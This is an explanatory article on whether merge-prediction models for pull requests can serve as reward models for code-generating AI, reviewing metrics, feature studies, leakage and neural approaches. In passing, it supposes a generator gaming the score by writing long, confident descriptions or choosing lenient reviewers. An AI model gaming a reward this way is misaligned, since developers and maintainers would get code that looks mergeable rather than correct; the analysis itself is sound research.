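# Merge-probability models as reward models for code generation

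## From merge decisions to a reward score: the background

A merge predictor is a statistical model that estimates how likely a software project is to accept a proposed code change. It learns from past proposals and records of whether the project's maintainers, who control what enters the code, accepted them. Researchers have built such models since about 2009, mostly to help maintainers decide what to read first. A reward model is a learned model whose score developers use to train a code generator or choose among its outputs. Both kinds of model can take in a code change and return a number between 0 and 1, and software projects produce merge records in bulk through ordinary work, so a merge predictor is an appealing candidate for a reward model. Whether using one would yield better code, or only code that looks mergeable, depends first on what a merge is.

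### From proposal to merge

On GitHub, a widely used code-hosting site, contributors propose changes through pull requests (PRs). According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, a contributor first creates a separate place to work, either a branch inside the project's repository (its store of code and history) or a fork, which is a copy of the whole repository. The contributor commits edits there, then opens a PR to merge them into the project's base branch. The PR page shows the written description, the commits, the results of automated checks such as tests and builds, and the diff, a line-by-line list of what changed. Forks let strangers contribute to open-source projects. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, anyone with read access can normally fork a repository, while small teams on private projects more often share a single one.

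Reviewers then read the diff. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* lists three decisions they can make: leave a general comment, approve, or request changes that the author should make before a merge. The author may push new commits in reply, and the exchange continues until someone merges or closes the PR. A PR can be closed for reasons other than bad code. GitHub's *Closing a pull request* gives two examples, that the change is no longer needed or that another branch offers a different solution.

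Gerrit, a review system that large projects such as OpenStack and LibreOffice use, makes the same process more formal. In Gerrit's own walkthrough, a contributor pushes a commit to a special review address, which creates a "change", and each reworked version becomes a new "patch set" of that change. By default, a change must pass two checks. For Code-Review, a person reads the code against the project's guidelines, style and other criteria and votes from −2 to +2. The change needs at least one +2 and no −2, and two +1 votes do not count as a +2. For Verified, usually an automated build server checks that the code compiles, passes its unit tests and performs as expected. Someone then submits the change, which merges it. A change can also be abandoned, and a short guide from RDO, a community that packages OpenStack, describes a button for restoring it.

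In Gerrit, "merged" combines the results of two checks, since a change normally has to pass both Verified and Code-Review. An automated test can handle Verified, but Code-Review requires someone to read the change.

Researchers turn this history into training data by labeling merged changes 1 and closed or abandoned changes 0. Fan, Xia and colleagues (2018) did this in *Early prediction of merged code changes to prioritize reviewing tasks* for 166,215 Gerrit changes from Eclipse, LibreOffice and OpenStack, leaving out those still open. They gave their model only the first patch set of each change, since a useful prediction has to come before the review. As a result, a change that reviewers sent back five times before accepting appears in the data as its first draft, labeled "merged".

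### What the probability means and how to grade it

A merge predictor is a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, here merged and not merged. Most classifiers compute a probability before assigning a category. A score of 0.7 is a prediction that about seven in ten similar changes will be merged. A user who wants a yes or no picks a threshold, often 0.5.

The base rate is the share of changes in a dataset that maintainers merged. In Fan and colleagues' data, it is 83% (138,288 of 166,215). A base rate this high makes weak models look strong. Suppose maintainers merged 80 of 100 changes, and a model marks 75 changes as "merged", 69 of them correctly.

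- Precision is the share of the "merged" verdicts that turn out right: 69/75, or 0.92.
- Recall is the share of the truly merged changes that the model finds: 69/80, or 0.86.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, that is $2PR/(P+R)$: here 0.89.

A model that marks every change as merged has a precision equal to the base rate, 0.80, and a recall of 1.00, so its F1 is also 0.89. A model that picks out 14 of the 20 unmerged changes therefore scores practically no higher. The same happens with real data. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) studied PRs from people and AI coding agents, about 92% of which were merged. Always answering "merged" gave an F1 of 0.957, and their best model, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), reached 0.958.

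AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen merged change scores higher than a randomly chosen unmerged one. If three merged changes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two unmerged ones score 0.6 and 0.3, the merged change scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. In the study by Pansuriya and colleagues, the always-merged rule has an AUC of 0.500 and the random forest has 0.676, so the forest orders about two-thirds of pairs correctly. This ability is modest, and it can't be inferred from the F1.

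Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of 100 changes that each score 0.9, about 90 should end in a merge. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a poorly calibrated reward model that assigns 0.9 to work that is correct only 60% of the time. The expected calibration error, a common measure of miscalibration, groups predictions by score and averages the gaps between predicted and observed frequencies, weighted by group size. If half of a model's predictions are 0.9 and come true 60% of the time, and the other half are 0.5 and come true 50% of the time, the error is 0.15.

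A model can be well calibrated and still rank changes poorly, or the reverse. A model that scores every change at the base rate is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5. Halving every score of a well-calibrated model ruins its calibration but leaves its AUC unchanged.

### One bug report, four patches

Suppose a small open-source library reads CSV files, which store tables as plain text. A user reports that the last row goes missing whenever a file does not end with a newline. An AI coding model writes four candidate patches for the project, all from the same account and within the same hour.

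| Patch | What it does | Lines changed | Description | Existing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Corrects the loop that drops the last row and adds a test for it | 14 | Two plain sentences | All pass |
| B | Makes the same correction inside a rewrite of the whole reader | 420 | One line | All pass |
| C | Writes a newline to the end of the user's file, then reads the file | 9 | Long, confident, neatly formatted | All pass |
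| D | Adds the last row after the loop, so that files with a final newline yield it twice | 5 | Two plain sentences | One fails |

A careful maintainer would merge A. B contains a sound fix, but the maintainer would probably ask for it without the rewrite, and B will be closed anyway once A is merged. The maintainer should reject C because a function that reads a file shouldn't alter it, and D is wrong.

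### Three uses for a reward score

In best-of-n selection, the generator produces n candidates, the reward model scores each, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. For the four patches, n is 4. Only the order of their scores matters, so adding 0.1 to every score would not change the choice. SWE-RM, a reward model trained by Shum and colleagues, is a language model that reads the full record of a coding agent's attempt at a task and answers YES or NO to whether the attempt succeeded. Its score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. Using SWE-RM to choose the best of 32 attempts raised the share of tasks that Qwen3-Coder-Max solved from 67.0% to 74.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked software tasks. This is evidence that a learned score can pick good patches, but SWE-RM learned from test results rather than merges, so it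 is not yet evidence about merge labels.

A reward score can also filter training data. Developers generate many solutions, keep those above some cutoff, and train the generator further on them. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, describes a program-repair system, Repairity, that uses test results mainly for this kind of filtering during data collection. Where there are no tests, a learned score could be used instead. Because a single cutoff would then apply to many different tasks, the score should be calibrated so that 0.8 means roughly the same thing for a CSV library as for an operating system.

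The most demanding use is reinforcement learning. The generator attempts tasks and receives a reward for each attempt, and over many rounds a training algorithm adjusts it to make well-rewarded attempts more likely. Some algorithms, called group-relative, compare an attempt only with other attempts at the same task. Shum and colleagues combined SWE-RM with tests. An attempt that resolved the issue received 1 plus the SWE-RM score, an unfinished attempt received −0.5 plus the score, and any other attempt received the score alone. A generator trained on this combined reward solved 54.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in a single try, compared with 51.8% for one trained on tests alone.

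They also found that a reward model can improve best-of-n selection and still fail in training. Two of their early reward models improved best-of-n results by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. Training went smoothly with one and collapsed with the other, whose AUC was 0.095 lower and whose calibration error was about three times as large. One pair of models is not enough to tell whether the lower AUC or the worse calibration caused the collapse, but it shows that best-of-n results alone do not reliably predict whether a reward model will work in training.

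### What tests leave out

Few rewards are better than tests that are reliable and take little compute to run, and Masud and colleagues recommend building on tests whenever they are available. In work on whole repositories, tests often lack both qualities. Running a large test suite after every attempt takes a lot of compute, and many projects have no test for the behaviour in question. Shum and colleagues add that the tests that come with real GitHub issues are often too specific and are sometimes unrelated to the issue. Pass or fail is also a coarse signal. Patches A, B and C would earn the same reward because they all pass, though only one of them belongs in the library.

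A differs from B and C in the kind of qualities that Gerrit puts under Code-Review: whether the code is readable, whether it follows the project's conventions, and whether it does something no maintainer would want. Nobody has a test suite for these qualities, but reviewers judge them every day, and the merge record captures some of their judgement without anyone having to pay annotators. This is the main advantage of merge labels over tests and purpose-made human ratings.

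Masud and colleagues name two risks of learned scores, calibration drift and reward hacking, in which a generator finds ways to raise the score without producing better code. For subjective qualities, they favour applying the learned score only to code that has passed its tests. In the CSV example, this would remove D and leave the reward model with the harder task of distinguishing A from B and C.

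### A tool for sorting a queue

Merge predictors come from a different line of work. Fan and colleagues built their tool for a reviewer who receives more than 20 changes a day and loses concentration after about 15. It sorts the day's changes by probability of a merge, so that the reviewer can look at the promising ones while still fresh. Of 200 developers they emailed, 62 replied and 59 of those said they needed such a tool, though people who like an idea are perhaps more likely to answer an email about it. In 2015 alone, OpenStack abandoned 17,030 changes, which had been open for a total of 184,170 hours.

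Other merge predictors were also meant to help reviewers and maintainers. *Early Prediction for Merged vs Abandoned Code Changes in Modern Code Reviews* (2019) presents PredCR, a tool that orders a reviewer's assigned changes by merge probability and updates the estimate when the author uploads a new version. Dey and Mockus, in *Which Pull Requests Get Accepted and Why?* (2020), wanted predictions right after submission, so that a new PR would not rank below an older one merely because it lacked comments. *Using Machine Intelligence to Prioritise Code Review Requests* (2021) reports that existing tools often order requests by whether a merge is likely or how soon it is likely to happen. Pansuriya and colleagues, writing when AI agents were already submitting many PRs, still present their predictor as advice for maintainers and warn against leaving the decision to it.

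When a merge predictor only sorts a queue, a bad score mostly just delays a change that a person will still read. The queue also mixes authors and tasks, so an author's track record is fair evidence about what to read first. Fan and colleagues found the author's past merge rate to be among their most informative inputs. That input is useless in the CSV example, because all four patches come from the same account. Contributors to a queue also do not usually write thousands of versions of a patch to find the one the predictor scores highest, but a generator in reinforcement learning does something close to that.

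### The argument in four premises

The case for using merge probability as a reward needs all of the following to be true.

1. The merge decision carries information about quality. When maintainers take patch A and refuse patch C, the outcome has to reflect the code often enough to be worth learning from.
2. A model can recover that information from change features, the inputs that the code generator controls, such as the diff, the tests and the description. Context features, such as the project, the author's history and the time of day, exist before anyone writes the code and are identical for A, B, C and D.
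3. The information survives the social and selection biases of the data. Maintainers may go easier on a colleague than on a stranger, and the changes that carry a label are not a random sample of what a code generator will produce.
4. The score keeps its meaning under optimisation. If long, confident descriptions went along with merges in the past, a generator trained on the score may learn to write more patches like C.

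The score has to withstand little optimisation when it is used to choose among four patches, and a great deal when it is used for thousands of rounds of reinforcement learning. But a predictor whose accuracy comes from the author's history instead of the diff will fail even at choosing among four, because it cannot tell patch A from patch D.

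## Merge predictors built on hand-made features

The first merge predictors all work from a table with one row per code change and one column per feature. A feature is a number that researchers thought might matter and wrote a script to compute, such as lines added, words in the description or the author's past merge rate. The model never receives the code itself. Because the features fall into groups, researchers can train a model on one group at a time to find out whether its accuracy comes from the change or from the circumstances around it, which the second premise depends on.

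### From keyword counts to track records

Jeong and colleagues (2009) tried to predict whether reviewers at Firefox and Mozilla Core would accept a bug-fix patch. According to Fan and colleagues, the features included the number of brackets in the patch, counts of keywords such as "boolean", "break" and "catch", and details from the bug report. None of the features recorded whether the author's earlier patches had been accepted. Jeong's team also proposed uses close to those of a reward model. According to *Early Prediction for Merged vs Abandoned Code Changes in Modern Code Reviews*, they suggested that a project could accept high-scoring patches automatically and that authors could score a patch before submitting it.

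Gousios and colleagues (2014) studied the same problem on GitHub. They used 12 features describing the PR, the project and the developer, including the share of the developer's earlier PRs that projects had accepted.

Fan and colleagues rebuilt both models and ran them on their own Gerrit data. Across projects, the AUC was 0.53 to 0.59 for the Jeong model, 0.64 to 0.68 for the Gousios model, and 0.71 to 0.74 for their own. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older models. Fan's team had no bug reports, so they dropped the features based on them from the Jeong model, and outside Eclipse they kept only eight keywords that many programming languages share. They also removed two of Gousios's features because they rely on a "core team", which Gerrit doesn't define.

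Fan's table has 34 features. Thirteen describe the code, six the text of the description, two the history of the files involved, seven the author's experience and six the author's place in the project's collaboration network. Most of the code features are plain counts of lines, files, directories and programming languages. One of the less obvious ones is entropy, which measures how widely a change is spread:

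$$-\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $n$ is the number of files and $p_k$ is the share of modified lines in file $k$. A change confined to one file has an entropy of 0, and a change split evenly between two files has an entropy of 1.

PredCR, the tool that updates its estimate with each new version of a change, came next. Its developers collected 146,612 changes from Eclipse, LibreOffice and GerritHub, of which reviewers had merged 88%. They cut the table to 25 features, dropping file history and the collaboration network and adding groups of features about the reviewers and the project. They then compared six kinds of model, including a small neural network that used the same features. LightGBM, a library for boosted trees, performed best, with an average AUC of about 0.85.

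Both teams sorted their changes by date into 11 equal windows, then trained on the earlier windows and tested on the next one. This is stricter than a random split, which would let a model learn from changes submitted after the ones it has to predict.

### How trees turn a row into a probability

Random forests and boosted trees both consist of decision trees. At each branching point, a decision tree compares one feature of the change with a threshold and sends the change down one of two branches. Training selects the feature and threshold that best separate merged changes from unmerged ones.

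Gini impurity is a common measure of separation. For two outcomes it equals $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of merged changes in a group, so it is 0 for a group with a single outcome and 0.5 for an even mix. Suppose maintainers merged 80 of 100 training changes. The impurity is then 0.32. Splitting by the author's past merge rate produces one group with 63 merged out of 70 and another with 17 out of 30, and the weighted impurity falls to about 0.27. Splitting by size produces groups with 41 merged out of 50 and 39 out of 50, and the weighted impurity barely changes. The training procedure therefore splits on the author's merge rate first. If the tree stopped there, a new change would score 0.90 or 0.57, the share of merged changes in its group.

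A single deep tree tends to memorise chance patterns in its training data. A random forest reduces this problem by averaging the outputs of hundreds of trees. Each tree is trained on a random sample of the rows, with only a few randomly chosen features available at each split. If a forest had three trees that output 0.90, 0.75 and 0.84, it would output 0.83.

Boosting fits trees in sequence, each to the errors that remain after the earlier trees, and adds their corrections instead of averaging them. The sum is usually in log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. With a base rate of 0.80, the model starts at 1.39. If one tree subtracts 0.6 and the next adds 0.2, the total is 0.99, which is a probability of 0.73.

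Merge predictors are often trained with extra weight on unmerged changes because these are rare. PredCR's developers set the weights so that both outcomes counted equally, and Fan and colleagues also penalized errors on abandoned changes more heavily. Full balancing helps a model identify unmerged changes, but it lowers the predicted merge probabilities, which matters if they are used as a reward. At a base rate of 88%, an ideal model trained with balanced weights would give 0.50 to a change whose real chance of a merge is 0.88, and 0.72 to one whose real chance is 0.95. The ranking stays the same, so best-of-n selection would not suffer, and a simple formula can undo the shift. But a developer who filters training data with a cutoff of 0.8 and doesn't correct the scores would discard most of the changes that maintainers accept.

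### Where the accuracy comes from

Both teams also trained a separate model on each group of features. The table labels each group as change or context and gives its model's AUC.

| Feature group | Examples | Kind | Fan's 34-feature model | PredCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Lines, files and directories changed; entropy | Change | 0.53–0.57 | 0.57 |
| Text | Length of the description; words such as "bug" | Change | 0.53–0.54 | 0.53 |
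| File history | Earlier edits to the same files, and by how many people | Mostly context | 0.51–0.57 | not used |
| Author | Number of earlier changes; past merge rate | Context | 0.65–0.68 | 0.67 |
| Collaboration network | Author's links with other authors and reviewers | Context | 0.57–0.62 | not used |
| Project | Recent merge rate; workload | Context | not used | 0.58 |
| Reviewers | Number of reviewers; their experience and recent activity | Context | not used | 0.77 |
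| All groups together | | | 0.71–0.74 | about 0.85 |

File history is a borderline case because an author has some choice about which files to edit. But candidate patches for the same bug will mostly touch the same files, so the feature can seldom distinguish between them. The reviewer list is context because it isn't part of the code. Gerrit lets an author name reviewers when creating a change, so an AI agent with enough access could choose its own, but a code generator shouldn't be rewarded for picking lenient reviewers.

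In both studies, features of the change itself predict merging barely better than chance, while the author's record predicts it much better. Fan and colleagues used Cliff's delta, which converts directly to an AUC, to measure how much each feature differs between merged and abandoned changes. The AUC is at most 0.54 for lines added and roughly 0.67 to 0.70 for the author's past merge rate, so sorting changes by past merge rate alone would come close to matching the full 34-feature model.

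The raw merge rates show the same pattern. In Eclipse, reviewers merged 84% of changes with fewer than 52 added lines and 81% of larger ones. They merged 86% of changes from authors with at least 104 earlier submissions and 79% of the rest. Changes with longer descriptions had a merge rate about five percentage points higher in Eclipse and LibreOffice, while description length made no difference in OpenStack.

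Fan and colleagues also trained their model on one project and tested it on another. The AUC stayed between 0.70 and 0.72, close to its AUC within a single project, which is useful for young projects without much history. The result also suggests that the model learned fairly little about the coding preferences of any one project's reviewers, and much more about a pattern shared across projects, that people whose changes were merged before tend to have them merged again.

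PredCR depends less on the author's record. It still reached an average AUC of 0.787 for new authors, who have little or no record. However, its strongest group of features describes the reviewers, and those features are no more helpful than the author's record for judging the code.

### Leakage, and how much it can add

Leakage occurs when a model's input includes information that wouldn't be available at the time of the prediction. A model that helps a maintainer sort open PRs can use the comments they have already received. But a reward model scores patches that nobody has reviewed, so it can't use comments, reviewers' votes or the time a PR stayed open.

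Dey and Mockus measure the difference unusually clearly in *Which Pull Requests Get Accepted and Why?*. They collected 483,988 PRs to 4,218 popular packages on NPM, the main distribution service for JavaScript code, and predicted whether a project would merge a PR within 30 days of its creation. About 6.5% of accepted PRs took longer and count as failures. From 50 candidate features, they kept the 14 that were most useful to a random forest.

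Three of the 14 features change after submission: the number of discussion comments, the number of code-review comments, and age. Age was the most important feature. Dey and Mockus defined it as the time from a PR's creation to its closure, capped at 30 days. A PR still open at the cap cannot have been merged within 30 days, so age alone determines its label. Age is also informative below the cap, because projects accepted about three-quarters of successful PRs within three days and tended to take longer to close unsuccessful ones.

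Dey and Mockus then retrained the model without the three features. They also trained both versions on PRs from before 2017 in a single package, bootstrap, a toolkit for building web pages, and tested them on its later PRs.

| Test | AUC with all 14 features | AUC without the three that change later |
|---|---|---|
| All packages, random split | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Future PRs to bootstrap | 0.94 | 0.77 |

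In the bootstrap test, the share of wrongly ordered pairs rises from 6% to 23%. Accuracy falls from 0.87 to 0.72, while always answering "merged" would have scored 0.58 on those PRs. The 0.95 mostly reflects how easy it is to guess the outcome of a review that has already happened, so it is poor evidence that merges are highly predictable.

The 0.89 and the 0.77 both exclude the leaking features, but the two tests differ in two other ways. A random split puts PRs from the same project, author and month in both the training and test sets, which makes the task easier. And across thousands of packages, a model gains from knowing that some projects accept nearly everything and others very little. The share of earlier PRs that the project had accepted was among the most important features, but it is far less useful within bootstrap alone. The study doesn't show how much each difference contributes,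 but the 0.77 is the better guide to how well a reward model would do, because a reward model has to choose between patches for the same project.

Leakage can be harder to spot. GitHub records an author's association with a repository, such as member or outsider, and this association was one of the strongest of the original 50 features. Dey and Mockus noticed that each author's association with bootstrap was the same on all their PRs, including the first. Newcomers do sometimes become members, so GitHub was probably overwriting old entries with the current status. A first PR could then be labeled "member" because the project had accepted it and later made its author a member. Dey and Mockus replaced the field with two features they could reconstruct from the dates: whether the author had submitted to the project before, and whether it had accepted any of those PRs. Neither mattered much,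 which strengthened their suspicion that the original feature was predictive because of leakage.

Fan and colleagues' model had a related fault. PredCR's developers found in the published code that it selected an author's earlier changes by creation date without checking whether reviewers had already decided on them. Suppose an author uploads five related changes on a Monday and the project abandons them all on Friday. The merge rate recorded for the fifth change would already count the other four as failures. The bug affects the model's most informative feature, so the AUC of 0.65 to 0.68 for author experience may be somewhat too high.

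PredCR itself may use some information from after submission. Its strongest feature group includes the number of reviewers on a change, which its developers treat as known at submission because authors usually name reviewers when they create the change. They acknowledge that reviewers are occasionally added later, and if their data holds the final list, the count would include those reviewers. They consider such cases rare and may be right, but the 0.77 for reviewer features would be the first result to recheck.

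### Do code-quality flaws predict rejection?

Dey and Mockus defined the quality of a PR as its probability of being merged. This definition works for sorting a queue, but using it to test whether merges track quality would be circular. Lenarduzzi, Nikkola and colleagues (2021), in *Does code quality affect pull request acceptance?*, measured quality separately. They ran PMD, a tool that checks Java source code against a set of rules without running it, on 36,344 PRs from 28 open-source projects. The rules cover design problems, such as oversized classes, and minor style issues. The PRs broke 253 of these rules 4.7 million times. The researchers counted how often each PR broke each rule and trained eight kinds of classifier, including random forests and boosted trees, to predict acceptance from these counts alone.

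All of them did little or no better than chance, with average AUCs from 0.498 to 0.513. The team also read 3,634 of the PRs, about a tenth of the total, and found no rejection in which a maintainer cited this kind of quality issue. Contributors had submitted 36 of those PRs specifically to fix flaws that such tools report, and maintainers rejected 20 of them, often replying that the fix was unnecessary or cosmetic.

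In Lenarduzzi and colleagues' data, projects accepted 48% of the PRs with at least one PMD flaw and 61% of those with none. The researchers nevertheless conclude that these flaws do not affect acceptance at all. They report a value of 0.12 from a chi-squared test and read it as a sign of independence, but 0.12 is what the same counts give for the phi coefficient, which measures the strength of an association. With this many PRs, an association of that size is far too large to be due to chance, though it is still weak. Predicting acceptance only from whether a PR has any flaw would give an AUC of about 0.56 across the pooled data, similar to the code features in Fan's study.

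Differences between projects could explain the gap, since some projects both accept few PRs and receive many flawed ones. That would fit the near-random results of the models, which the team trained separately for each project. Some labels may also be wrong, which would push any model's AUC towards 0.5. The study counts a PR as accepted only if GitHub marks it as merged or a commit to the main branch closed it, and the researchers admit that maintainers may have merged some PRs by hand without leaving such a trace. The study's 8% acceptance rate for Spring Boot, a large and active project, is hard to believe.

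The choice of PMD also matters, because the rules that PRs broke most often include ones about missing comments, variable names that are too long, and variables that could have been constants. Many competent maintainers don't care about these. So the study is decent evidence that a style checker's output is a poor substitute for a maintainer's judgement. It is much weaker evidence about correctness, test coverage or fit with the project, and Lenarduzzi and colleagues name defects and tests as measures that might have given a different result.

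### Human and agent pull requests in 2026

In July 2026, Pansuriya and colleagues applied the same approach to AIDev, a dataset of PRs from people and AI coding agents. To avoid leakage, they used only information a maintainer could see when a PR was opened. Their features cover the PR's text (such as the length of its title and body, and whether it contains links or code blocks), the size and spread of the diff, the PR's purpose as roughly guessed from keywords, and context such as the repository's stars, its main language and the hour of submission. The features don't include the PR author's track record, which makes the study more relevant to rewards than most earlier studies.

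The abstract presents F1 scores above 0.95 as proof that acceptance prediction is feasible, but the random forest's 0.958 is only 0.001 above the score for always answering "merged". Writing F1 in terms of counts shows why it proves so little:

$$F1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of merged PRs that the model marks as merged, $FP$ is the number of unmerged PRs it marks as merged, and $FN$ is the number of merged PRs it misses. The formula does not include unmerged PRs that the model correctly identifies. A model that marks every PR as merged has an F1 of $2b/(1+b)$, where $b$ is the base rate. At a base rate of 0.918, that gives an F1 of 0.957 without any training.

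The reported precision and recall give a rough picture of the forest's predictions. Out of 1,000 PRs, maintainers merge 918 and close 82. The forest predicts that about 995 will be merged and identifies only about 4 of the 82 that are closed. Logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up weighted features, identifies about 31 of the 82 but also rejects about 177 PRs that maintainers merged. Its F1 is much lower, at 0.866. A reward model exists largely to recognise bad patches, but at this base rate a developer who selected models by F1 would choose the forest, which accepts nearly all of them.

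The forest's AUC of 0.676 is more meaningful, but it may be too high. Pansuriya and colleagues split their data into five parts with equal shares of merged PRs, but they don't mention separating the data by project or date. PRs from one repository could appear in both training and test data, and a particular combination of stars, forks and language can identify a repository almost as well as its name. When they sampled equal numbers of human and agent PRs, the forest's AUC dropped to 0.609. The pooled model may have gained some of its accuracy by distinguishing human from agent contributors, but balancing also leaves less data to train on, and the study does not separate these explanations. In the same balanced test, logistic regression had a slightly higher F1 than the forest (0.932 against 0.929) but a lower AUC (0.571).

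Body length and title length ranked among the forest's most important features, above most measures of the diff. Pansuriya and colleagues warn that these features predict acceptance but do not cause it, which matters once a generator can lengthen its own descriptions.

### How much the change features recover

The second premise requires a model to recover information about quality from what the code generator controls. Results from hand-made features suggest that it can recover a little. Code or text features alone reach AUCs of 0.53 to 0.57 on Gerrit. The AIDev model reaches 0.61 to 0.68 without author history, but repository features, which would be identical for every candidate patch, contribute to that result. Change features could contribute more in combination with other features than they do alone, since a 400-line diff may mean something different from a newcomer than from a veteran.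 In both Gerrit studies, the full model beats its best single feature group by a fair margin, although other context features could account for much of that gain.

The results may be weak because maintainers' decisions depend less on the code than one would hope, which would also undermine the first premise. Or the decisions may depend on the code in ways that counts of lines and words can't express. In the CSV example, reversing one comparison in patch A's corrected loop would make it drop the first row of the file instead of the last. The patch would still have the same number of lines, files, entropy and description, so its row in the table would be identical and the model would give it the same score, however much data it had trained on.

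The errors that Pansuriya and colleagues examined support the second explanation. Some of the PRs that their models wrongly expected to succeed had clear titles, concise descriptions and small diffs, but maintainers rejected them after finding semantic problems, missing tests or code that would be hard to maintain. Those judgements about quality depend on information that the table of features did not include. The AUC of about 0.57 for code features is therefore better read as a lower bound than as an upper bound on how well a diff can predict whether a PR will be merged. Finding out how much better the predictions can get requires a model that takes the code itself as input.

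## Neural networks and language models that read the change itself

A neural network can take the diff and the description as input, so nobody has to choose in advance which properties of a change to count. The text also contains details that the counts miss, such as a reversed comparison. So far, networks and language models have extracted less information from the code than one might expect. It isn't yet clear how much of the shortfall is due to the models, to the short excerpts that some of them received, and to the merge labels.

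### How text becomes a score

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols such as "<". The network stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. Its layers combine the embeddings of the change's tokens, in order, into one list of numbers that represents the whole change. A final layer turns that list into a merge probability.

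To train the network, developers run past changes through it and measure how wrong each prediction was. The usual measure for two outcomes is binary cross-entropy:

$$L = -\left[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability, and $y$ is 1 for a merged change and 0 for an unmerged one. For a merged change, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The training algorithm repeatedly adjusts every number in the network slightly to lower the loss, making many passes through the data.

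Neural networks that read the change itself need far more data than a random forest, because they must learn from the labels which of thousands of tokens matter, while a random forest starts from features that a researcher already considered relevant. Networks also have a maximum input length, which real diffs often exceed.

### Does a patch resemble the project's code?

An early approach avoided the need for merge labels in training. Hellendoorn, Devanbu and Bacchelli (2015), in *Will they like this?*, started from a survey in which reviewers on GitHub named conformance to a project's code style as one of their top priorities. To measure conformance, they used language models, which estimate the probability of each token from the tokens before it. A language model trained on a project's code gives high probabilities to code written the way the project usually writes it. The standard summary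 of these probabilities is the cross-entropy, the average surprise per token in bits:

$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

If a four-token line has probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/16, its cross-entropy is 2 bits per token. A line with more unusual names or layout would have a higher cross-entropy.

The rejected changes in *Will They Like This?* contained code that was significantly less similar to the project's existing code. This is consistent with the near-random results that Lenarduzzi and colleagues got from PMD. PMD applies the same rules to every Java project, whereas a language model trained on one project learns that project's habits, including those PMD would count as flaws. A maintainer could easily care about the project's habits and ignore PMD's rules.

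A significant difference can still be small, though, and resemblance is a narrow kind of quality. Patch B might well score worse than patch A because it rewrites the whole CSV reader in its author's own style. Patch D is wrong, but it would probably look as familiar as A because it adds a row after a loop in ordinary code.

### The first networks trained on diffs

Nijessen (2017), in *A Case for Deep Learning in Mining Software Repositories*, trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM) directly on merge labels. An LSTM processes tokens one at a time and carries a memory of the earlier ones forward. One version received only the diff, and another also received the title and description. Nijessen compared both with two random forests, one using hand-made features computed from the same material and the other also using features of the developer and the project.

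The PRs came from Java and Ruby projects. Projects had merged more than 85% of the PRs in the original dataset, so Nijessen kept equal numbers of merged and unmerged ones. Random guessing therefore gives an accuracy of 0.50. Each cell gives the accuracy for Java, then Ruby.

| Test | Network, diff only | Network, diff and text | Forest, same material | Forest with developer and project features |
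|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.61 / 0.60 | 0.63 / 0.62 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.74 / 0.72 |
| Later PRs | 0.55 / 0.61 | 0.58 / 0.63 | 0.54 / 0.60 | 0.73 / 0.75 |
| Projects not in the training data | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.56 / 0.57 | 0.57 / 0.58 | 0.68 / 0.70 |

The diff-only network did about as well as the forest with the same material, using only a tiny part of each diff. To save computing power, Nijessen cut every diff after 150 tokens, while the average Java diff had 32,683. In the thesis's example diff, the lines that name the first file and locate the change take up about 50 tokens before any code appears. The network also ignored every token outside its 50,000-token vocabulary, which removes many of a project's own names. The result is mildly encouraging because even a small part of the diff carries some signal.

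However, most of that signal disappears in unfamiliar projects, where the diff-only network reaches only 0.55. In every test, adding information about the developer and the project raised the better network's score by 10 to 15 percentage points. As with hand-made features, context predicts merges far better than the change does.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, İçöz et al., 2025) lists two neural networks from 2019 that predicted whether reviewers would approve a change. In 2022, Li and colleagues presented CodeReviewer, a model trained on large-scale open-source review data. Its tasks include estimating the quality of a code change, writing review comments and refining the code, according to *MATHLIBPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026). Quality estimation is closer to a reward model's job than merge prediction is, because its target is the change itself rather than whether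 the PR is merged.

### Code, text and context in one model

Chen, Bao and colleagues, in *E-PRedictor*, combined both approaches. They collected 475,192 PRs from 49 of the most popular projects on GitHub and predicted the outcome from information available when the author opened the PR. E-PRedictor works in three steps:

1. RoBERTa, a language model trained on ordinary text, turns the description into 768 numbers. CodeBERT, a similar model trained on text and code, does the same for the added and deleted lines.
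2. A further layer compresses the two lists into 30 numbers. Chen and colleagues trained this layer and both language models on the merge labels, with the cross-entropy cost described above.
3. XGBoost, a library for boosted trees, combines the 30 numbers with 46 hand-made features and outputs a probability.

With randomly split data, the F1 is 0.901 for merged PRs and 0.605 for rejected ones, and the AUC is 0.854. The F1 for merged PRs is again less impressive than it looks, because a logistic regression in the same comparison reached 0.864 by marking practically every PR as merged. The score for rejections is more informative. About 75% of the PRs that E-PRedictor marks as rejected were actually rejected, but it finds only about half of all rejected PRs. When Chen and colleagues trained it on earlier PRs and tested it on later ones, the AUC fell to 0.816 and the share of rejected PRs it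 found fell to 44%.

They also removed one group of inputs at a time and repeated the time-ordered test. The AUC of the complete model is 0.816.

| Removed input | Kind | AUC without it |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor's profile, such as followers and past merge rate (15 features) | Context | 0.784 |
| Description, as encoded by RoBERTa | Text | 0.788 |
| Counts from the PR, such as lines changed, description length and whether it touches tests (18 features) | Mostly code and text | 0.804 |
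| Project's profile, such as recent commits and PRs (13 features) | Context | 0.812 |
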